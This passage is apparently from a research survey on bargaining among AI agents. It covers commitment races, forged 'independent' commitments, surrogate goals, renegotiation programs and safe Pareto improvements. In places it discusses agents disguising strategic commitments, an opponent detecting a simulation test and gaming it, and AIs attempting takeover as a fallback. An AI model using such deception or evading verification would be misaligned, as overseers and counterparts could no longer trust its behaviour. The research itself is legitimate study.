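One reply is that symmetric standards, such as an even split of a pie, are focal, meaning that they stand out as the obvious choice even when the sides can't communicate. Stastny and colleagues point out that when a game looks the same from both sides, every impartial standard leads to the same solution, such as tossing a fair coin between the two players' favourite outcomes. Focal points can also rule out extreme claims in lopsided games. For example, no impartial standard favours payoffs of 1 and 11 over payoffs of 15 and 10. But in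 the tariff negotiation, several symmetric rules could each seem like the obvious one. DiGiovanni also considers finding a more focal solution less important than the problem of agents that have reason to reject every symmetric bargain.

Another reply is that fair standards win out over time. DiGiovanni accepts much of this, noting that evolution tends to favour a preference for symmetric fairness. In the pie game, suppose some opponents accept whatever is left and the rest insist on half. A demand for 50 always succeeds, while a demand for 60 succeeds only against the first group, so it earns more only if that group makes up over five sixths of the population. High demands should therefore be uncommon among agents with ordinary experience of bargaining. But an AI that has mostly met opponents who accept whatever is left might believe they make up more than five sixths.

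DiGiovanni also argues that this kind of selection favours fairness only when others can see it and respond by treating the agent better. If two agents must each commit before seeing the other's commitment, neither can earn better treatment by being fair, so a history of rewards for visible fairness gives little assurance about how they will behave.

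## Telling whether a commitment was made independently of one's own policy

A fairness-conditioned policy refuses unfair demands so that others will not gain by making them. But some demands would come regardless of the policy, and refusing those gives up a deal without discouraging anyone. *LDT (and everything else) can be irrational* quotes an example from Yudkowsky's *Ultimatum Game*: nobody should reject the "offer" of a field that yields an "unfair" amount of grain. Turning down this year's harvest will not make the field yield more next year.

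An agent could therefore refuse strategic demands and yield to independent ones. A commitment is independent if the other side would have made it whatever the agent's policy, so to recognise one, the agent has to judge what the other side would have done if that policy had been different.

### Four sellers

Whether a commitment was made independently of the agent's policy is different from the easier questions of whether the other side committed first, without any contact, or without predicting the agent's response. Suppose a buyer meets four sellers, each bound to charge 60 for something the buyer thinks should cost 50.

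| Why the seller must charge 60 | Committed before the buyer chose a policy | No messages exchanged | No prediction of the buyer | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The seller's late father fixed the price in his will. He had often haggled with the buyer and foresaw that the buyer would pay. | Yes | No | No | No |
| An AI seller read the buyer's published bidding program, then locked in its price without ever writing to the buyer. | No | Yes | No | No |
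| A dealer who has long traded with the buyer recently copied a rival's pricing rule, without considering how anyone would respond. The rival had grown rich on the rule because this buyer always paid. | No | No | Yes | No |
| A new tax law fixes the price. Ministers consulted the buyer and expected it to pay, but they needed the revenue and would have passed the law anyway. | No | No | No | Yes |

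The dealer's case is the easiest to misjudge because nobody in it made a forecast. But if the buyer had refused to pay, the rival would not have prospered and the dealer would have had nothing to copy.

The answer can also depend on whose policy one imagines changing. Suppose a gang sends a $5,000 ransom demand to each of 10,000 firms, spending $100 per firm. The gang makes money if more than 2% of them pay. Because it cannot see any single firm's policy, each firm can truthfully say that it would have received the demand anyway. But if every firm pays for that reason, the gang makes a large profit, whereas it would stop if they all refused. A firm that expects the others to reason as it does should therefore ask what would happen if all their policies changed together.

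Payoffs alone also don't show whether a commitment was made independently of one's own policy. *Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"* describes blackmail as giving the target two options, both worse for the target than a "default", which is what happens if the blackmailer decides not to blackmail. The essay then raises the question of why this default should matter, since it is no longer possible once the blackmail has happened. One answer is that the default shows what the blackmailer would have done with nothing to gain from the target.

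Courts face a similar question when they decide which threats are unlawful. Elhauge (2016), in *Contrived Threats versus Uncontrived Warnings*, argues that a threat of otherwise lawful action is unlawfully coercive only if it is contrived, meaning that the action would not have occurred if threats had been impossible. For example, an owner who tells a town that a loss-making factory will close without a subsidy is giving a warning, but threatening to close a profitable factory just to get a subsidy is a contrived threat. Elhauge's test involves imagining that threats were impossible, while the test for independence involves imagining that the target had a different policy. The two tests usually agree because a contrived threat is pointless against someone who never yields.

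### What recognising independence is worth

In the earlier game of Chicken, winning is worth 5, yielding −1 and a crash −100, while the fair coin toss is worth 2. Suppose that some drivers have independently committed to dare. The rest are strategic: they can see a driver's policy, and they commit to dare only if this earns them more than 2. Consider three policies for dealing with drivers who have committed:

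- Never yield to them.
- Yield only to those whose commitment is independent, assuming for now that one can always tell.
- Ignore where the commitment came from and yield about 34 times in 35, following the probability rule that makes daring unprofitable.

Strategic drivers gain nothing by committing against any of these policies, so they accept the coin toss. The table shows a driver's average payoff for different shares of opponents who committed independently.

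| Policy | 1% independent | 5% independent | 20% independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never yield | 0.98 | −3.1 | −18.4 |
| Yield only to independent commitments | 1.97 | 1.85 | 1.4 |
| Ignore origins | 1.94 | 1.71 | 0.83 |

When 5% of opponents are independently committed, ignoring the origin of commitments earns only 0.14 points less per meeting than recognizing it perfectly, and it gives nobody a reason to disguise a commitment's origin. The rule does sound odd when taken literally, since it means staying in the path of one rolling boulder in 35. It also does much worse when the other side minds conflict less. If committed drivers lose only 5 in a crash, the rule must refuse them 30% of the time, and the average falls from 1.71 to about 0.4, while perfect recognition would still earn 1.85.

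Independence can also be a matter of degree. Let *a* be the probability that an opponent commits to dare against a driver who always yields to commitments, and *b* the probability against one who never does. The commitment is fully independent of the driver's policy if *a* and *b* are equal. Compared with the fair value of 2, a driver loses 3 by yielding and 102 by crashing, so the expected payoff is 2 − 3*a* for always yielding and 2 − 102*b* for never yielding. Always yielding is better when *a* is less than 34*b*.

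Suppose *a* is 60% and *b* is 2%. Yielding then has an average payoff of 0.2 and refusing has one of −0.04, so the driver is slightly better off yielding, even though yielding makes the commitment 30 times as likely. If *b* is only 1%, refusing has an average payoff of 0.98 and is clearly better.

An agent that yields to an independent demand can end up with less than a cruder opponent gets. *LDT (and everything else) can be irrational* describes a game in which two players each name a whole number of dollars and get what they named if the total is at most $10, and nothing otherwise. The post argues that some agents do better in this game than agents that follow logical decision theory, which choose as if they were settling every decision or prediction that depends on the same reasoning. A machine that always names $9 gets $9 against anyone who prefers $1 to nothing. But if nobody built the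 machine with such opponents in mind, a player who names more than $1 only loses the $1 they could have had.

### Forging independence

An exception for independent demands gives strategic agents a reason to look independent. In Chicken, a driver who passes as independent gets 5 instead of the fair 2, so the exception is safe only if faking independence takes more than 3 off the driver's payoff. In general, the loss from faking must exceed what the demand gains over the fair deal. In the pie game, someone who passes off a demand for 90 as independent gets 40 more than from an even split, so a safeguard that works for small bargains may fail for large ones. A forger may also be able to reuse the same false history. A driver who gives up 30 to create one gains 3 at every meeting and comes out ahead from the eleventh meeting on.

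If the forgery might fail, its value depends on whether the forger is really bound. A driver who is only pretending can go back to the coin toss when caught. If the pretence works half the time, it is worthwhile as long as making it lowers the driver's payoff by less than 1.5. But a driver who has really thrown out the steering wheel will crash if the other driver detects the forgery and refuses to yield. Even if making this forgery doesn't lower the driver's payoff, it does better on average than the coin toss only if it works more than 102 times in 105, about 97% of the time.

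This is the same limit as in the probability rule, under which an agent refuses one committed driver in 35 at random. That suggests using the rule as a baseline for judging any method of detecting forgeries. If a detector lets an agent refuse forgers at least that often but independent drivers less often, it deters forgery at least as well as random refusal does, with fewer pointless crashes. Even weak evidence about a commitment's origin is therefore useful if forgers are really bound, because an agent can still refuse at random but do so more often when the evidence points to forgery.

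An overly suspicious detector can be worse than the probability rule alone. If a detector catches nine forgers in ten but also mistakes one independent driver in ten for a forger, its user averages −10.9 against independent drivers, compared with −3.8 under the probability rule.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argues that powerful agents need not worry much about opponents that behave like "rocks with ultimatums", because such opponents are either as stupid as actual rocks or the creations of more intelligent beings. In the second case, one is bargaining with the creator. One reply to the post adds that although a rock cannot respond to a refusal, refusing its demand can discourage the earlier decision to become or create one. If most rocks turn out to come from strategic agents who hid their involvement, others will suspect all rocks, and hiding a rock's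 origin will stop working.

The drawback of this suspicion is that an agent refusing every rock also refuses the independent ones. This is the first policy in the table, which averages −3.1 when 5% of opponents are independently committed.

The post's author had assumed that an agent too simple to simulate its opponent could not be responding to the opponent's policy, but after reading the reply thought this might be wrong. A complex agent may still decide by simple rules, and a simpler agent could imagine some of them. For example, it takes little intelligence to guess that an opponent gives way to anyone who has already committed.

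### Sending a delegate

A strategic agent can make a commitment without giving up its own ability to bargain by sending a delegate who cannot bargain. A company might leave complaints to a clerk who has no power to grant refunds, or sell through a program with a fixed price. The clerk can honestly tell a customer, "The rule isn't up to me, and I've never thought about how you would respond."

Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024), in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, analyse a delegate whose behaviour is completely transparent. Alice can lend money to Bob, who acts through a robot, or walk away. If she walks away, both get 0. If she lends and the robot cooperates, each gets 20. If it defects, she loses 100 and Bob gains 100. For a fee of 2, Alice can inspect the robot and learn the exact probability that it will cooperate, but she cannot inspect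 Bob.

Once Alice has paid for the inspection, she will lend to any robot that cooperates more than 100 times in 120, or about 83.3% of the time. Bob therefore prefers a robot that cooperates 83.5% of the time to one that always cooperates. Lending to the 83.5% robot earns Alice an average of only 0.2, which doesn't cover the inspection fee, so she has no reason to inspect. Without inspections, Bob would send a robot that defects, so Alice walks away.

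The robot would treat any lender the same way, and its code doesn't have to mention Alice. But Bob chose 83.5% because of how Alice responds to robots. Whether a commitment is independent depends on the decision that created it, and inspecting the delegate does not reveal that decision. Inspecting whoever sent the delegate may not be enough either, because one delegate can appoint another.

### Imitating the obstinate

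Strategic agents can also pass as independent by holding out. *Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) models two players bargaining over a pie, each with a small chance of being an obstinate type that always demands a fixed share and refuses anything less. Both know how common these types are, but neither knows whether its opponent is one. A rational player starts by imitating an obstinate type, because a player known to be rational soon has to concede to an opponent who might still be obstinate. Bargaining then becomes a war of attrition, with each side waiting for the other to give in.

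Suppose both players demand 60 of a pie of 100, each is obstinate with probability 1%, and delay reduces the value of a deal by about 10% a month. A player who gives in gets 40, so it loses about 4 by waiting a month. If the other side gives in first, the player gets 60, a gain of 20. In equilibrium, each side gives in at a rate of about 20% a month, because the other's expected gain from waiting a month is then 20% of 20, or 4, which offsets the loss from delay and leaves it indifferent between waiting and giving in.

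At these rates, one side usually gives in after two or three months, but a few standoffs last much longer. The probability that a player still holding out is obstinate rises from 1% at the start to about 11% after a year and 37% after 18 months. By month 23 all the rational players have conceded, so anyone still holding out must be obstinate. Each rational player gets 40 on average, no more than it would have got by conceding immediately, and delay destroys over a fifth of the pie's value.

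If 60 is the only demand that players can imitate, this loss persists as obstinate types become rarer, but Abreu and Gul show that it disappears when players can choose among a rich set of demands. A player who makes a greedier demand is in a weaker position because convincing the other side of their obstinacy takes longer. As obstinate types become very rare, players therefore settle on moderate demands and agree quickly, and two equally patient players split the pie about evenly.

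In *Bargaining and reputation*, Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015) tested the model in a laboratory by introducing obstinate types. Participants imitated them, as the theory predicts.

### Evidence about a commitment's origin

An agent could examine how the other side came to make its commitment instead of waiting to see who holds out. This is difficult because independence depends on what the other side would have done if the agent's policy had been different, and most records show only what happened.

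A trusted timestamp shows that a commitment existed by a certain date. A cryptographic commitment, which seals a text like the hashed seed for the dice, also shows that nobody has changed the text since. Both can rule out that the commitment was a response to later events but, as with the timestamp tie-break, they can't rule out that it was a response to a prediction. The father in the first example could have had his will timestamped, and it would still have been aimed at the buyer. Someone can also seal ten different demands and open only the most convenient one, unless a register shows how many were sealed.

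Running source code on inputs that never occurred can show what would have happened, but only if it is the code of whatever made the decision. The code of a fixed-price program shows that it will charge 60 however the buyer responds, which would be true whether or not that price was chosen in response to the buyer's policy. If another program chose the price, the buyer could rerun that program against a version of the buyer that never pays more than 50. If it still chose 60, the commitment would be independent of that change in policy. The buyer can't run this test if a human executive chose the price, because there is no code to rerun.

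Training records might show that an AI system learned to demand 60 by practising against partners who gave way. To find out whether the demand depended on the partners giving way, someone would have to retrain the system with partners who refuse. Verifying that a particular training run produced the system would make its records more trustworthy but would not replace this experiment. The experiment also would not show whether the developers chose the original partners with a future opponent in mind.

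Simulating the other party shows what it would have done if one's own policy had been different, but only if one simulates the right moment. In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) study a player who can pay to learn what the other will do. The player learns the other's action but not the reason for it, and simulating can give the other side an advantage. If simulation is subsidised, the player will always simulate and then choose the best response, so the simulated player is in effect the first to commit. In Chicken, this removes the equilibrium in which the simulated driver swerves and the simulating driver wins.

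A driver could instead test for independence by simulating the opponent's original decision to throw out the steering wheel, but replacing the driver it expected to meet with one who never yields. A strategic opponent would then keep the wheel, while an independent one would throw it out anyway. However, Kovařík and colleagues point out that the other side might supply fake source code or change the code after sharing it. The simulated agent must also be unable to tell that it is in a simulation, and they expect this may become difficult to ensure as AI agents grow more capable. An opponent that recognises the test can throw out the wheel just to look independent, because a simulated crash does it no harm.

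In its 2026 agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk treats verifying counterfactuals as an open research problem. Agents would need to verify a counterfactual, for example, to prove that joining a fallback scheme had not raised their demands. The Center also suggests, more speculatively, that advanced AIs could make their commitments depend on the beliefs and decision theory behind the other side's commitment. An AI that could do this reliably could treat the tax law and the father's will differently, even though both fix the same price.

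Without such tools, the best available evidence may be how the other side has treated opponents who were known to refuse. A strategic driver avoids committing to dare against them, while an independently committed driver dares anyway. A strategic driver that wants to pass as independent therefore has to crash into known refusers too. Each crash lowers its payoff by 102 compared with the fair outcome, which cancels the gains from 34 successful imitations. If more than one in 35 of the drivers it meets are known refusers, imitation loses on average. A long record of daring against refusers is therefore good evidence of independence, but two AI systems meeting for the first time may have no such record.

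## Fallback agreements for when demands still clash

The designs so far all try to prevent incompatible demands, and all of them sometimes fail. Another approach leaves the demands unchanged and makes the clash less destructive. Before bargaining, both sides agree that if their demands clash, they will accept a milder outcome than the one they would otherwise have caused.

Such an agreement is a safe Pareto improvement if it leaves no side worse off, whatever the sides' original strategies. An agreement qualifies if it changes only what happens after a clash and makes that better for both sides, and nobody has to predict how the bargaining would have gone. An agreement to split a pie evenly doesn't qualify, because a side that would have got 60% would get only 50%.

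Simulated conflict is the simplest example. In the earlier dispute over territory worth 100, war is worth 10 to country 1 and 50 to a strong country 2, which would win 70% of the time. A lottery that gives country 2 the territory with probability 70% is worth 30 to country 1 and 70 to country 2. If they hold the lottery instead of fighting, each country gains 20 and keeps the bargaining position that its army gave it. The Center on Long-Term Risk mentions single combat as an imperfect historical precedent. But the two countries must agree on the 70% figure. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* points out that one side may suspect the other of bluffing about its strength and have no way to check.

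### Instructing a delegate

Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2022), formalized the idea with a story about two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, and an oil-rich desert between them. Each country can demand the desert or refrain, and can send its army or only its leader. A country that sends its army can invade one that doesn't, so both send armies. If both then demand the desert, they fight a devastating war. The two parliaments leave the decision to expert commissions whose choices they can't predict.

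The parliaments can still improve matters by each telling its commission to send only the leader, and to treat a clash between the two leaders' demands as if it were as bad as war. Each instruction applies only if the other parliament gives the same one, since otherwise a country that kept its army could invade the other. The commissions now face a game with the same structure as the original. If they would have gone to war, they now send two leaders who both demand the desert, which harms nobody.

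This argument assumes that the commissions ignore any option that is worse than another no matter what the other side does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. It doesn't require anyone to estimate the probability of war. But suitable instructions can be hard to find. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that deciding whether any exist is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly.

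### Surrogate goals

One side can sometimes achieve something similar alone. Baumann's 2017 blog post *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* suggests that an agent add a "meaningless" goal to the ones it already has. Ideally, anyone who wants to threaten the agent will then target this goal instead. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, the post gave the method its name, but Oesterheld had already proposed it in unpublished work in 2016.

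Suppose a criminal demands 40 from a firm and threatens to wipe its data, which would cost the firm 100 and the criminal 5. The firm's AI agent gives in to such threats 60% of the time, so the criminal gains an average of 0.6 × 40 − 0.4 × 5 = 22, and the firm loses an average of 64. Now the firm makes its agent care about a worthless file exactly as much as about the data. Deleting the file would cost the criminal only 4, so threatening to delete it earns the criminal an average of 22.4. The criminal switches to the file, and the firm's average loss falls to 24 because the threats the criminal carries out no longer destroy anything of value.

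For this to work, the agent must give in equally often to both kinds of threat. If it gives in to threats against the file less than about 59% of the time, the criminal does better by threatening the data again. If it gives in more than 60% of the time, it makes threats more profitable and may attract more of them. The Center on Long-Term Risk calls this balance "concession equivalence" and notes that an agent could adopt it as a policy for answering threats, without changing its goals more broadly.

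Baumann explains in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that private information makes the balance hard to strike, because the two sides may not know how attractive each threat is compared with the other. If deleting the file turned out to cost the criminal 6, threatening it would earn only 21.6, and the criminal would keep threatening the data.

### A program that renegotiates

DiGiovanni and colleagues build fallbacks into program games. Their *renegotiation program* contains a default program, which is whatever the player would otherwise have submitted, and a renegotiation function, which maps each outcome to a replacement that leaves neither player worse off.

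1. It checks whether the other side's program is also a renegotiation program.
2. If so, it works out what the two default programs would do against each other.
3. It looks up the replacement that each side's renegotiation function gives for that outcome, and compares the two.
4. If the replacements match, it plays its own part in the replacement.
5. If they differ, it plays its own part in the default outcome.
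6. If the other side's program doesn't renegotiate at all, it runs its default program as usual.

Suppose both defaults in the Scheduling Game accept only their own principal's favourite slot. If both renegotiation functions replace a missed meeting with slot 3, each principal gets 1 instead of 0. The replacement can also be a milder conflict. In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk, two AIs negotiate over the values of a successor. One demands a 50% share, and the other demands 80% and backs this with a doomsday device. With renegotiation programs, they make the same demands, but if these clash, both attempt a takeover without doomsday devices.

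A self-interested player seems to do no worse by submitting such a program than by submitting its default. If the opponent doesn't renegotiate, or proposes a different replacement, the program acts just as the default would have. If the proposals match, the player does at least as well as it would have with the default. This assumes that opponents don't treat a renegotiation program worse than they would treat its default. DiGiovanni and colleagues find such punishment implausible, because the program acts the same towards those opponents as its default would.

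But step 3 can fail. Slots 1 and 2 are also improvements on no meeting, so one principal might propose slot 1 as the replacement and the other slot 2. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the SPI (safe Pareto improvement) selection problem. Choosing among improvements is itself a bargaining problem, and the sides may fail to solve it for the same reason their original demands clashed.

### Accepting a set of fallbacks

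To make agreement more likely, DiGiovanni and colleagues let each program accept a whole set of replacements. Suppose Aliceland and Bobbesia make clashing demands over territory worth 100, which they can divide however they like, and a war would leave each at −50. Aliceland's program accepts any improvement on war that gives Bobbesia at most 20, and Bobbesia's accepts any that gives Aliceland at most 30. Each program then follows these steps.

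1. It checks that the other program is of the same kind. If not, it runs its default.
2. It works out the default outcome, which here is war.
3. It finds the outcomes that both sets contain. Here these are the improvements on war that give Aliceland at most 30 and Bobbesia at most 20.
4. If there are any, a shared selection function picks one that no other outcome in the overlap improves on. Here it picks 30 for Aliceland and 20 for Bobbesia. If the sets don't overlap, the default outcome stands.
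5. It plays its own part in the result.

The countries waste 50 but avoid the war. They must use the same selection function, but DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that neither has a reason to hold out for a particular one, because a player who dislikes the function can compensate by accepting a different set.

### The Pareto meet minimum

According to DiGiovanni and colleagues, players who haven't coordinated on a fallback can still be sure of the *Pareto meet minimum*, which gives each side its worst payoff among all the efficient outcomes. In the war game, the efficient outcomes are the divisions that use up the whole territory. The worst of these for each country gives it 0, so the Pareto meet minimum is 0 for both Aliceland and Bobbesia. This is as bad for each country as surrendering, but 50 better than a war. The table compares this with the earlier games.

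| Game | Payoffs after a clash | Pareto meet minimum |
|---|---|---|
| War over territory worth 100 | −50, −50 | 0, 0 |
| Chicken | −100, −100 | −1, −1 |
| Scheduling Game | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Pie worth 100 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

In Chicken, guaranteeing players the Pareto meet minimum means that they lose face when their demands clash, instead of dying in a crash. The guarantee adds nothing in the pie game, where a clash is already no worse than surrender.

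To secure the minimum, each player accepts more replacements for the outcome the programs would otherwise have reached. Aliceland also accepts any outcome that raises Bobbesia's payoff to 0, or leaves it unchanged if it is already higher, as long as Aliceland gets at least 0 and no less than it would have had. If the programs would otherwise have led to war, Aliceland therefore adds every outcome that gives Bobbesia exactly 0 and itself anything from 0 to 100. Bobbesia likewise adds every outcome that gives Aliceland exactly 0 and itself anything from 0 to 100. The only outcome that both countries add is the one in which each gets 0.

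The extension has to depend on the other side's program. Suppose the programs would otherwise settle on 40 for Aliceland and −10 for Bobbesia. If Aliceland always accepted 0 for each country, the selection function might pick that outcome, and Aliceland would lose 40. Under the rule above, Aliceland adds outcomes that give Bobbesia 0 and itself at least 40. If both countries follow the rule, Bobbesia gains 10 and Aliceland loses nothing.

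The main theorem concerns programs that are best for each player given its beliefs. If such programs would leave someone below the Pareto meet minimum, each player can extend its set without lowering its own expected payoff, and if all of them do, each gets at least the minimum. The players' beliefs about one another may be wrong. But the theorem does need some assumptions:

- The players can reach a continuous range of outcomes, for instance by using lotteries.
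- Adding options that are at least as good for everyone as the current choice never leads the selection function to a choice that is worse for someone.
- Each player is certain that programs that don't renegotiate will treat a renegotiating program just as they would treat its default.
- Each player is certain that opponents won't respond to the extension by withdrawing options from their own sets.

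A player who extends may only break even, so the guarantee also requires that players choose the larger set when they are indifferent.

Players can't count on much more than the minimum. Suppose Aliceland is almost sure that Bobbesia will accept any fallback that gives Aliceland up to 99. Aliceland then has no reason to accept a fallback that gives Bobbesia more than 1. If Bobbesia believes the same about Aliceland, the only fallbacks both accept give each at most 1, and they end up with 1 each out of 100. Further rounds don't necessarily help much. For any number of rounds, DiGiovanni and colleagues construct beliefs under which the outcome improves with each round but still ends up as close to the minimum as one likes.

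### Insurance against conflict can raise demands

A fallback leaves nobody worse off as long as demands stay the same. But agents who expect a mild fallback may demand more, just as insured people may take more risks.

In Chicken without a fallback, daring is better than swerving only if the other driver swerves more than 99 times in 104. With a fallback at the Pareto meet minimum, two drivers who both dare get −1 each, the same as a driver gets for swerving when the other dares. If the other driver swerves with probability *q*, daring is worth 5*q* − (1 − *q*) and swerving is worth −(1 − *q*), so daring is better whenever *q* is above 0. If both drivers take this into account, both dare and get −1, which is worse than the average of about −0.05 they would get in the equilibrium without a fallback. The fallback would have helped them if they had kept their old strategies.

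The prospect of higher demands can also keep the other side from joining, as in the earlier example of Friendly and Clippy. Without a fallback, Clippy expected 74 from demanding 80. Suppose a fallback would raise Clippy's payoff in a clash from 20 to 30. Joining is then worthwhile only if Friendly remains at least 88% likely to yield. If the fallback emboldens Friendly to yield only 70% of the time, Clippy expects 65 and stays out.

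For this reason, the Center on Long-Term Risk asks what an agent's demands must not depend on. Its 2026 agenda considers two conditions:

- *Participation independence*: the agent's demands are the same as if the other side hadn't joined the fallback scheme.
- *Foreknowledge independence*: the agent's demands are the same as if it had known, before setting them, that the other side wouldn't join.

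The first condition addresses Clippy's worry because, when it holds, joining leaves Clippy's bargaining position no worse than staying out. Renegotiation programs automatically satisfy the condition when players choose them independently, since each program makes the same demand whether or not the other side renegotiates.

But participation independence doesn't prevent the bad result in Chicken. A driver who expects most others to have joined the scheme may decide to dare against everyone, and will actually crash if it meets a non-member who also dares. This driver satisfies participation independence because it treats members and non-members alike, but it violates foreknowledge independence because it would have swerved if it had known that the other driver wasn't a member. The Center on Long-Term Risk has not settled whether foreknowledge independence is necessary and finds the precise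 argument for it less clear, though some researchers consider it important.

Foreknowledge independence may also affect when an agent should adopt a surrogate goal. If the agent adopts the goal before setting its demands, it cares about the threats those demands will provoke and has no reason to inflate the demands. If someone else sets the demands first, knowing that the threats will later target a surrogate goal, that person has nothing at stake.

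### An offer that invites tougher bargaining

Lukas Finnveden, credited in the Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda, found a problem with the theorem's last assumption about beliefs, which is that opponents won't withdraw options. In the paper's algorithm, a player that extends its set offers the Pareto meet minimum to any opponent that uses the same kind of program, however hard that opponent bargains.

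Suppose Bobbesia can settle for a fallback worth 40 or hold out for one worth 80. If a failed attempt means war, which is worth −50, holding out is better only when it works more than 69% of the time, since 80*r* − 50(1 − *r*) must exceed 40. If Aliceland has extended its set, a failed attempt leaves Bobbesia with 0 instead of −50, and holding out is better when it works more than half the time. The extension therefore gives Bobbesia a reason to withdraw options it would otherwise have accepted, so Aliceland can't be certain that extending its set is harmless.

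Under the proposed fix, Aliceland extends its set only if Bobbesia doesn't bargain harder because of the extension. Holding out then risks war again, and the threshold returns to 69%. In April 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk thought this looked straightforward but had not formally confirmed that it works. Aliceland would have to verify what Bobbesia would have accepted without the extension, which is another counterfactual. An opponent that sets its demands by coarse facts, such as whether the other side uses fallbacks at all, might also demand more from everyone who uses them.

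Oesterheld has raised a more basic problem, the "justification gap". An improvement on the default need not be better than every other strategy. The instructions to the two commissions make both countries better off than if the commissions had played the original game. But if Aliceland's parliament expects Bobbesia to give way, it may prefer to order its commission to demand the desert with the army no matter what. One response is to look for changes that improve on any original strategy. Renegotiation programs are meant to do this, since any program can serve as the default. Oesterheld also discusses splitting the decision in two, so that an agent first adopts a surrogate goal and only then considers other commitments.

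### Promises that others can check afterwards

Fallbacks that work through a delegate's goals or code require others to see how the delegate makes decisions. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) look for fallbacks that an outsider can verify just by watching what the players do, so that courts or reputation could enforce them.

In the main example, melting ice opens a seaway between two countries. Each can claim the disputed part by sending its navy or by making an announcement. If both make announcements, each gets a payoff of 2. If only one sends its navy, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both send their navies, they fight and each gets −10. Either country could also claim the whole seaway, but international outrage makes that a bad idea for a country that does it alone.

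The countries agree to play a *token game* first. Each secretly writes "navy" or "announcement" on a piece of paper, and they reveal the papers together. The words have no effect by themselves, but the countries have promised to turn each pair of words into an agreed lottery over real actions. If the first country writes "navy" and the second writes "announcement", both claim the whole seaway. With probability 2/3, the first country sends its navy and the second only announces, which gives them 8 and −1. With probability 1/3, they swap roles. On average, the first gets 5 and the second gets 2.

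| Words on the papers | Payoffs in the original game | Average payoffs in the token game |
|---|---|---|
| Both "announcement" | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 |
| One "navy", one "announcement" | 5, 0 | 5, 2 |
| Both "navy" | −10, −10 | −4, −4 |

Each payoff *v* becomes 0.6*v* + 2. (Sauerberg and Oesterheld print −5.5 for the last outcome, but their formula gives −4, which the countries can reach by tossing a coin between a naval war and joint control.) No payoff falls, and the incentives stay the same because the same formula applies to every payoff. In both games, a country does better by choosing "navy" only if the other chooses it with probability below 3/13. So the token game, unlike the fallback in Chicken, doesn't encourage either country to be more aggressive.

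This feature also limits what token games can do. An efficient outcome can't get better for one player without getting worse for the other, so the formula must leave its payoffs unchanged. If each player's payoff differs between two efficient outcomes, the formula must leave both of those payoffs unchanged for each player, and a straight-line formula that does so changes nothing. In ordinary Chicken, a win for either driver is efficient, so a token game can't help.

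Sauerberg and Oesterheld also consider promises not to take certain actions, and promises that depend on what each side would have done by default. If all players can credibly reveal their defaults, they can improve on any inefficient outcome. Players can seldom do so, but one exception is a player who has announced a plan to copy some public figure's strategy.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, extend token games in several ways, including by adding payments between players. They generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. Changing the delegates' goals, as with the commissions, could produce a safe Pareto improvement in about 6% of the games. Plain token games could produce one in 9%, and token games with payments in 46%. But in most of the games where payments helped, only one player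 could gain. When both could gain, payments tended to make it harder to agree on which improvement to use, because players can also use them to shift gains from one player to the other.

They also propose selling the risk of a clash to an outsider. In one version of Chicken, a crash gives each driver −9, a winner gets 5, a driver who gives way gets 1, and two who swerve get 3 each. The drivers play a token game, and if it ends in a "crash", they both actually swerve and pay an outsider 12 each. Each still ends up with −9, so the incentive to avoid a clash is unchanged, but there is no real crash. The outsider buys the right to these payments in advance. If each driver refuses to give way one time in six, the right is worth 24/36, or about 0.67, which the drivers share. The scheme works in almost any game where some outcomes have a lower total payoff than others. However, the outsider must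 have no influence on play, and the players must make no other commitments before the sale.

### Keeping the option open

An agent can't use a fallback that conflicts with a commitment it has already made. The Center on Long-Term Risk expects advanced AIs to use safe Pareto improvements by default but worries that early AIs or their developers may rule them out by mistake. For example, developers might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs then killed everyone who could give approval, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. The Center suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't possibly consult anyone.

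The agenda also includes planned tests of current language models. Some would check behaviour, such as whether a model recommends an irreversible commitment that rules out fallbacks, or fails to suggest a fallback when one would clearly help. Others would check whether models understand the definition of a safe Pareto improvement, reason correctly about other parties' incentives, can identify which questions experts still dispute, and look for relevant information before a high-stakes commitment. The researchers plan to start with simple conversations and move on to negotiations between AI agents that delegate to subagents. By April 2026, they had found that models were mostly poor at conceptual reasoning about the subject, even when given a good deal of context.

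The training focuses on clear mistakes because broader training could backfire. A model that learned to be wary of all early commitments might also delay those that make a fallback possible, such as a surrogate goal that has to be adopted before any demands are made.

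## Commitments that are partial, may fail, or can be revoked at a cost

A fallback makes a clash less harmful but leaves each commitment as firm as before. Weakening the commitments instead lets an agent caught in a clash get out. Schelling's house buyer, for example, valued the house at $20,000 and stood to forfeit $5,000 for paying more than $16,000. With a forfeit of only $1,000, the buyer could still have bought from a seller committed to a price of $18,000, paying $19,000 in total. But a seller who knew the size of the smaller forfeit could hold out for a price of almost $19,000.

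The bet is a weak commitment because the buyer can revoke it at a price. A commitment can also be weak because it binds only with some probability, as when a leader makes a public demand without knowing whether voters will punish a retreat. An agent may also commit gradually, giving up a few options at a time.

### Backing down at a known price

Dutta (2012), in *Essays on the Impact of Commitment on Bargaining and Efficiency*, studies two players who each name a demand, knowing the penalty each would incur for backing down. If the demands add up to more than 100, each player chooses whether to stick to its demand or accept what the other's demand leaves. A player who accepts incurs a penalty of *k* for every point by which its share falls short of its demand. If both accept, they meet halfway between their demands. If both stick, they get nothing.

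Suppose *k* is 1 for both players and both demand 60, which together is 20 more than is available. A player who backs down alone gets 40 but loses 20 as a penalty, leaving 20, while the other gets 60. If both back down, each gets 50 and loses 10, leaving 40. Each player prefers backing down to a deadlock but would rather the other did it, so this is another game of Chicken. In the equilibrium where each backs down half the time, one clash in four ends in deadlock.

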